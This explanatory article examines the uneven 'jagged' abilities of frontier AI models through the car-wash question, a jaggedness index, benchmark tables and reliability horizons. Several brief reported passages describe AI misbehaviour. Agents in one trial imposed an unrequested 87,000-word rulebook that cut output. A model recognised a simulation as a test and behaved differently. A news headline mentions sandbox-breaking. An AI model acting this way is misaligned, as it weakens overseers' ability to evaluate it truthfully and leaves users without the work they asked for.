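# Spiky intelligence: the uneven abilities of frontier AI models, and whether one algorithmic change could even them out

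## What spiky intelligence means and how it is measured

Spiky intelligence, which many researchers call "jagged", is a profile of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human one. The term describes frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and in particular large language models, which take in and produce text. The Indian Express reported that in the summer of 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In February 2026 a much easier question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

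### The car-wash question

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon user who had tried it on those four assistants. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports what happened when Wunderlich then put it to 53 models for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many of them. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Over ten tries, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and, surprisingly, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Thirty-three, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose it. Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same forced choice, and 71.5% picked "drive", which is a higher rate than most of the models achieved but well below the 100% one might expect for such a simple question.

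In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later, undated poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 recommended walking, and GPT-5.5 recommended driving. Grok 4, which had a perfect score in the earlier test, now recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving, and its answer identified the question as a known AI test, which is a good reason to distrust improvements on a question this famous. The results apply to that generation of models and not to later ones. At a conference on 20 April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, asked how Opus 4.7 could rework a code base of a hundred thousand lines and yet tell him to walk to the car wash. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports the remark, and Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes the conference.

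Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain why the models get the question wrong. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts, with the distance raised to 100 metres. The model gave no correct answers to the bare question, 6 when the prompt described the user's car and said it was in the driveway, and 17 when the prompt instead required it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17, the written task was about the car and not the person. The test covered only one model and one question, with few trials, but nothing inside the model changed between prompts, so it must already have been able to answer correctly.

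Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 traps of the same general kind, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or to fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models and avoided 54.8% of the traps; eight of the 12 avoided fewer than 30%. The researchers kept the items that had made a strong model fail, so these figures do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. More tellingly, models sometimes mentioned the obstacle and then carried out the impossible plan anyway. When the researchers removed the misleading framing and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it.

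*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the mechanism more closely in seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It varies the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computes how much more probable each model makes "walk" than "drive". For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking faded with distance, as it should. For the car wash, distance should not matter, yet in all seven models the preference faded along much the same curve as for coffee, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car acted as one factor among several, when it should have decided the answer. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away.

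Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which one small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right choice. A model that is merely cautious by habit will pass the first half of each pair and fail the second. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time the constraint applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where nothing called for it, compared with 10% for human raters. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of 0.82 for Opus 4.6, 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.87 for the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their own agreement decided which scenarios entered the test. Still, the best models came close to people over this wider range of unstated constraints. The ten models tested missed a constraint most often when it was of the same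 narrow kind as in the viral car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination, so that question shows a real gap but is a poor measure of its size.

### Where the term comes from

The observation is older than language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Moravec's paradox of 1988, which held that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people manage without effort, needed far more. People had been judging the difficulty of tasks by how hard they found them, which turned out to be a bad guide to what would be hard for machines.

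The term "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier". According to the summary in Gans (2026), *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, access to AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The boundary between the two kinds of task did not follow how difficult people perceived them to be. The experiment studied people working with AI, so its results reflect their misplaced trust as well as the model's errors.

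In 2024 Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves, with the phrase "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express quotes his description: "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically". In people, he said, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a school math problem about picking kiwis, to which Apple researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Additions like this made several models do much worse.

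"Spiky" is a looser term with no founding paper. Karpathy wrote in his review of 2025, excerpted in hsu.cy (2025), that models "spike" in capability near subjects where a computer can check the answers, and Morris and colleagues refer to spikes and valleys throughout. In practice, people use the two adjectives interchangeably.

However, these researchers use the same terms to describe unevenness at different scales. Morris and colleagues compare broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual reasoning. Mitchell and Gans are at least as interested in cases where a model solves one version of a problem but fails a nearly identical one. An improvement could raise visual reasoning to the level of mathematics without helping models solve the problem about undersized kiwis.

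### How models acquire their skills

Whether a single change could even out a model's abilities depends on how the unevenness arises. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model a broad range of skills that nobody chose individually.

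Later stages are more selective. Developers train the model on conversations and on human judgements of which answers are better. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts that succeed. Each simulated task and its scoring rule form a training environment. According to Karpathy, OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first model to demonstrate this kind of reinforcement learning. Developers usually use the same method to make reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

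Transfer is improvement in an untrained skill caused by training a different one. For example, practicing geometry proofs might also make a model better at planning errands. A lot of transfer would make spikiness hard to sustain. Sample efficiency is how few examples or attempts a learner needs. A player who picks up a card game in five rounds is more sample-efficient than one who needs five thousand. Continual learning is gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do this in Jo's experiment. It corrected itself in 95% of the bare trials when asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", but the next trial began from the same parameters, and the model recommended walking again.

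An algorithmic change is a change in a model's architecture, its training objective or its learning rule. The architecture is the layout of the network; today's language models use one called the transformer. The objective is what training rewards, such as predicting the next word. The learning rule is the procedure that uses errors to adjust the model's parameters; today this is mostly back-propagation. More computing power, more data and new practice tasks do not count. Jo's reworded prompts do not count either, because they leave the model unchanged. They are closer to a change in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory.

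Introducing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was an algorithmic change because it added a new objective, but adding a thousand environments to an existing training run is not. A user who notices only that the new model is better at mathematics can't tell which of the two happened.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues wanted a number that could stand in for the anecdotes. Their method starts from a human baseline, meaning the group of people whose scores a model's scores are compared with. For each task $i$, take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human mean $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score. A value of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, and −1 puts it the same distance below. Values beyond a limit $C$, for example 3, count as $C$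 or $-C$:

$$z'_i=\max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their mean:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

A model has $J=0$ if it is the same distance above people on every task, or the same distance below them on every task. The index therefore measures only how uneven a model's abilities are, and readers also need the mean z-score to know how the model compares with people overall.

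The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

| | Human mean (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, z-score | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, score | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
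| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within the top 3% of the human group in mathematics and near the 16th percentile in visual reasoning, so its $J$ was 1.50. Its successor did slightly better in mathematics and much better in visual reasoning, so its scores were more even and $J$ fell by about 0.6.

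Morris and colleagues say they use a population instead of an individual as the baseline because nobody is equally good at everything. A population's average scores also vary between tests, since some tests are harder for everyone. Expressing each model score relative to the human mean removes this variation, so a model whose scores rose and fell with the human mean, to the same degree, would count as smooth.

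This choice leaves open how high $J$ runs for a single person, which the paper does not address. If skill at each of the two tests were normally distributed among people and the two skills were unrelated, about one person in five would have an index of 0.91 or more, and about one in thirty would reach 1.50. Such people would be rarer if the skills were positively correlated, as people's scores on mental tests generally are. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be unusual but not unheard of for a person, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be less unusual. This comparison covers only two tasks, and a real verdict needs many more. Morris and colleagues offer their figures only to illustrate the method and leave estimates for actual models to future research.

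Choosing which tasks to include is harder. The paper considers three kinds of list. The first covers cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which psychology groups into a manageable ten to twenty categories. But nobody has shown that a model's scores on these predict its practical usefulness, and a list drawn from human psychology may leave out skills that people lack. The second covers practical skills, such as coding or writing, which mean more to users. Catalogues of these skills are enormous (one European list has about 14,000 entries), so any short selection is somewhat arbitrary. The third covers the tasks people give to deployed models, which matter most to policymakers and change with the economy. A developer who picked only tests with checkable answers would probably report more even abilities than one who also included tasks involving errands and car washes.

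The choice of human group matters just as much. The worked example compares the models with experts on mathematics and with people in general on the visual puzzles. If average adults replaced the mathematicians, the AIME z-score would very likely reach the limit of 3. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the models' answers were the same. It would still fall from the older model to the newer one, but by a different amount.

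The maximum score on each test also distorts the index. A perfect AIME result has a z-score of 2.50, while a perfect ARC-AGI-1 result has a z-score of only 1.57, because people's scores on ARC-AGI-1 are high and widely spread. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would therefore still have a $J$ of about 0.47. Neither Gemini model could reach a $J$ of zero on this pair by improving, because both already have AIME z-scores above 1.57.

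Clipping causes the opposite problem. Morris and colleagues clip scores for good reason. Without a ceiling, a few vastly superhuman scores would swamp the rest, and a task that no human can do would make the formula infinite. They concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful level, such as the 99th percentile of people. Wherever the ceiling is, a model above it on every task has $J=0$. Such a model could be four standard deviations above people at one task and forty at another and still count as perfectly smooth. That may suit someone who cares only whether any abilities remain below the human level, but the index cannot show whether the unevenness itself has gone.

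### Gaps that users cannot see

A single score per test also averages out variation within the test. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs, but knowing this gives a user very little basis for deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Gans, an economist, builds his model around this problem. In his account, the trouble with jagged systems is less their average quality than users' inability to observe where the quality drops.

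He places all possible tasks along a line. At scattered points on it the AI has the correct answer, and in between it has to interpolate. The correct answers themselves wander randomly from one task to the next (Gans uses Brownian motion, the mathematics of a drifting particle), so interpolation gets riskier with distance from the known points. For a task $x$ in a gap between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

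$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length. Longer gaps are therefore worse, and users also land in them more often because they take up more of the line.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose planks sag between the pylons. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. Someone walking across covers four-fifths of the distance on the long spans, so the span they experience averages 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate no more than 6, the bridge will seem acceptable by the engineer's average when it isn't. When the known points fall completely at random, the average gap a user experiences is twice the ordinary average. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would therefore overstate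 reliability.

A walker who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans, and so would gain from a bridge that is too dangerous to cross blind. Similarly, if each AI answer came with an accurate signal of its uncertainty, users could choose when to rely on it. Users can also learn from experience where a model is reliable, though Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

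His treatment of scale is the most contestable part. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every crossing is safer, but the walker still spends four-fifths of the crossing on the long spans, and the experienced span is still 1.36 times the average one. Gans sees this as one reason headline scores can improve while surprising failures persist. The result is theoretical and depends on the new pylons being added evenly. A developer who found the long spans and added pylons there first would make the spans more even as well as making the bridge safer.

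## Where frontier models exceed people and where they fall short

In late 2026, frontier models' average scores differed widely between kinds of work, and averages can also hide weak spots within a single test. The newest broad set of results is for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all users but restricts work in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

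Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists several dozen scores for Fable 5.2, most of them Anthropic's own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares some of them with scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* covers paid remote work. Scores for people are scarcer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects several from earlier research, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all of the test's interactive puzzles.

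| Ability (test) | Best score | Human score | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 89.6% | none given | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Help Net Security |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 87.7% | 65% (experts) | o3 | December 2024 | Margondai and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 79% | 100% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Mowshowitz; ARC Prize Foundation |
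| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | none given | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | none given | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Controlling a simulated two-arm robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | none given | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Computer tasks, full completion (OSWorld 2.1) | 55% | none given | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
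| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 53.9% | none given | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Paid freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 16.1%, since exceeded | accepted professional work is the pass mark | Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | The Decoder |
| Real household tasks | 12% | 100% (assumed) | robots in general | 2026 | Margondai and colleagues |
| Legal work (Legal Agent Benchmark) | 8.6% | none given | GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |

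Seven of the eleven rows have no human score, so they can't show whether a model is ahead of people or behind them. The jaggedness index couldn't include these rows either, because it needs a human mean and spread for every task. The percentages also aren't comparable between rows, because 55% on a hard test may be a greater achievement than 90% on an easy one.

### Strengths

GPQA allows a direct comparison with experts. When researchers built it in late 2023, PhD-level specialists answering questions in their own fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised, and the best model scored 39%. Just over a year later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% across all the fields.

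A team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The task takes an enormous amount of exacting work, but mathematicians had already found the proof.

Two results in theoretical physics are better evidence of original research. Both use holographic duality, the idea that a quantum theory without gravity can describe certain universes that have gravity. A 1983 result showed that black holes form abruptly as such universes heat up, provided the universes are large. Physicists began the corresponding calculation for very small universes in 2003 but found it too laborious to finish. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own and found that black holes form abruptly there too. The second result gives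 the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity in a simplified universe. Physicists had already chosen the 2003 problem and knew roughly how to solve it, but they lacked the time or patience for the calculation, which are much less of a constraint for models.

The most ambitious coding demonstration also depended on volume of work. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (further instances of a model, working on parts of the task). The result boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. It is hard to judge how good this is without a human team attempting the same job, but no individual programmer could write and test so much in eight days.

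In cybersecurity, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 software vulnerabilities in a benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off. Mowshowitz notes that this lead shrinks when there is a limit on how many reports Mythos may submit, so some of its advantage comes from reporting more candidates. All of the flaws were also already public, so the model may have read about some of them during training. New discoveries are more convincing evidence, and Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability-discovery figures in scans of Firefox.

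### Work that has to be finished

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer through ordinary programs. On version 2.1, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit but only 55% when only fully completed tasks count. Small error rates can produce a gap this large. For example, a model that got each of five independent steps right 89% of the time would finish the whole task 56% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and partial credit isn't a success rate per step.

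The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar all-or-nothing standard to entire jobs. It uses 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and count the project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The index leaves out physical work and work that requires dealing directly with the client, so it probably overstates how much freelance work models can do.

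When Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of its projects. Many of the failures had several causes. In 45.6% of failures the work was below professional quality, in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed, and in 17.6% there were corrupt or unusable files. Agents did best when they created something, such as a logo or sound effect, from a simple prompt, and worst when they had to edit existing material or follow a long brief.

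By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Mowshowitz describes Fable 5.2's further improvement as large. The failures had also become harder to spot. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked unprofessional only on close inspection, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still flawed.

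The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones. The AI evaluators ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. Their scores were off because judging this work properly means opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which is what agents are worst at. This is a reason to be wary of any benchmark of professional work that relies on an AI judge.

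Models also still have difficulty running a business over a long period. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model manages a small business for a year. Margondai and colleagues report that every model in the original tests had runs in which it got stuck in loops and never recovered. Fable 5.2 also did poorly. According to Andon Labs, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory. But the model had recognised the simulation, and in its reasoning it treated failing suppliers and customer complaints as possible traps. Its caution may have been a sensible response to an obvious test, so the low score is weak evidence of how well it could run a real business.

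Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. That figure covers robots in general, not robots controlled by Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, but RoboDojo is a simulation and doesn't test whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar home.

Models are also uneven across languages. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026), seven agents attempted tasks with simulated email, calendars and other apps, first in English and then in ten other languages. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The drop in success rate outside English ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model. Within a model family, larger models did not have smaller gaps. The researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the agents and most of the rest to faulty machine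 translation, so the real disadvantage is perhaps half as large as measured. A model can evidently know a subject in many languages but be less good at acting on instructions in them, since Fable 5.2 scores 96% on GMMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge.

### Taste and judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used Fable 5.2 before its release and describes his trials in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answered "almost". These are one user's observations on tasks he chose and usually judged himself, but he tried things that benchmarks rarely include.

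Some of the results were excellent. Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. He then asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter-like service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had submitted it. He stopped before launch, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product, so nobody knows whether the model could have run the business.

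Other results were accurate but badly judged. Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model first produced a joyless fifteen-week website with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without drawing on what Auden had said about them. Mollick found no major factual errors in the final site, and the model made each correction in minutes, but only after he pointed out the problem. He admits that his instructions may be partly to blame.

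The research paper Mollick commissioned from Fable 5.2 had a similar problem. It was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The model chose the question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. But the model did not properly preregister its methods, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results. No human has fully checked the findings.

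Another trial shows what can happen when this tendency continues for days. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's trials, Fable 5.2 and its subagents built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied, so Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. Within days, output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. The agents had set up an internal bureaucracy for the polishing, with an 87,000-word rulebook. A human manager would probably have noticed that the rulebook had become a bigger project than the worlds.

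Anthropic has found lapses of judgement in scientific work too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its account of a biology exercise that gave expert teams 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done it in that time without the model. Yet none of the reports so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered. It tended to cite papers that were only superficially relevant and to treat minor variations on existing work as new.

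Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, rated it well below the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's relaxed view of the risk from Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Both assessments could be right, because a tool can nearly double the pace of research by doing the laborious parts, even if people still have to decide what is worth doing.

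### Reliability as a separate gap

A model may be able to do a task and still fail it half the time. METR measures this reliability with time horizons, which express the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model completes tasks at its 50% horizon half the time and tasks at its 80% horizon four times out of five. The tasks come mainly from software and research engineering. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

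Margondai and colleagues describe an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a simple model in which the risk of a fatal mistake is constant over time. If a model's 50% horizon is $h$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

In this statistical model, each additional $h$ of work halves the chance of success, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon for success rate $p$ is therefore $h\log_2(1/p)$, or $0.32h$ for 80% and $0.0145h$ for 99%. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is a little over five hours and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, whereas the formula gives nearly a third. Estimates for very high success rates depend heavily on the statistical model being right, but they show why a system that sometimes does two days' work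 unaided may still need supervision on a 15-minute task.

How models compare with people also depends on the time available. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These results, from Stanford's 2025 report, are for much older models. Now that a system can build a working operating system in eight days, the point at which experts overtake agents has clearly moved, though nobody knows how often such a project would succeed if Anthropic repeated it.

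Longer horizons do not by themselves make a profile more even, because a model could become more reliable at software without improving at legal work. But if one weakness, such as a model's failure to notice its own mistakes, causes errors everywhere, fixing it would lengthen horizons in many kinds of work at once.

### Profiles across many abilities

Separate benchmarks miss whatever nobody thought to test, so some researchers start from a list of human mental abilities instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) lists ten, each worth 10 points out of 100. Models at the time scored close to zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information. Perfect storage would therefore add about 10 points if it did not improve the other nine abilities. The paper scores retrieval of stored knowledge separately, so perfecting both storage and retrieval could add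 up to 20 points, minus the model's existing retrieval score.

Whether 10 points is a large part of the gap depends on the rest of the profile. For a model with a total score of $T$ and nothing for storage, the share is

$$\frac{10}{100-T}$$

A model that scores 60 out of 100 is missing 40 points, and memory storage accounts for 10 of them. If the model had perfect scores on everything else, it would score 90, and storage would account for the whole gap. Memory's share of the gap therefore grows as other weaknesses disappear, even if memory itself does not change. These figures are a minimum because they count only the points for storage itself. Anyone who thinks better memory would also improve reasoning or planning will expect a much bigger effect, and the scores cannot show whether that is true.

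A second profile, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests models' awareness of themselves and their surroundings. Its 14,381 items cover 15 functions in four groups: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The overall score weights the four groups equally. In one metacognition test, a model answers hard questions and gives its confidence in each answer, which is then compared with its accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence to a set of answers and only 60% of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on those answers.

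The researchers tested 18 models and gave a shorter, 153-question version of the test to 36 people. On this version the engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. With only 12 people in each group, a difference of 0.1 is too small to separate the best model from the engineers. The highest model score exceeded all three human groups on nine of the 13 functions compared, but these scores may have come from different models. The median model beat people on only one function, recognising whether it was under test or in ordinary use. Most models were notably behind people in metacognition and self-awareness.

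The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, and their successors may do better, but the finding agrees with other evidence. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence whether or not their answers were right. In November 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was still poor at judging novelty.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare a model's abilities with what a job requires. In their analogy, knowing that a high jumper clears two metres is more useful for predicting her next jump than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her past ones, because the percentage doesn't show how high the bars were. They define 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, attention, spatial understanding and communication. A language model rates how much of each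 capability a benchmark question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that only a small minority of people reach). A system's capability is the level of demand at which it begins to fail.

They profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work depends on. Performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, so models from competing companies had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. This makes it more likely that the unevenness comes from something the companies share, possibly the architecture, training methods or data, and less likely that it comes mainly from one company's choices. However, the study has no matching profile for people, so it can't show which of the shared weaknesses are unusual by human standards. Its suitability scores also reflect how important a capability is, not whether a system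 has enough of it for the job.

### How fast weaknesses have disappeared

ARC-AGI's designers choose puzzles that people find manageable and models do not. On ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in 2025, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, typically in about two minutes, while the best models scored below 5%. Margondai and colleagues still counted the test as a clear human advantage at the end of that year.

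Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026, when the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, less than eight months after the test appeared, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, or 97.7% with a harness that uses the model provider's own features.

Control of robots in simulation improved even more abruptly. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% ten weeks later. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's skills with physical robots extend to tasks it was not explicitly trained on.

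Other weaknesses have persisted. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, but models still fail to complete most projects. Fable 5.2 raised the best Claude score for full completion on OSWorld 2.1 from 53% to 55%, and on the Legal Agent Benchmark from 6.4% to 7.2%. On ProgramBench it scored 85.6%, below the cheaper Opus 5.5's 91.2%. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and some tests get much harder near the top. Still, if a single deficiency caused all these weaknesses and the newer models had largely overcome it, scores on legal work and computer tasks should have risen along with those on the puzzles.

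An improved score on ARC-AGI may not mean that the underlying weakness has gone. The test is famous and developers want to do well on it, so, as with the car-wash question, a model can improve more on the test than on similar problems elsewhere. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 show that current methods can overcome a dramatic failure on puzzles of that kind within months, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has fixed a general inability to cope with new situations.

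### Gaps outside the model

Some apparent weaknesses come from a model's tools or harness rather than the model itself. The most direct way to check is to change these while keeping the model the same, and see whether the score changes.

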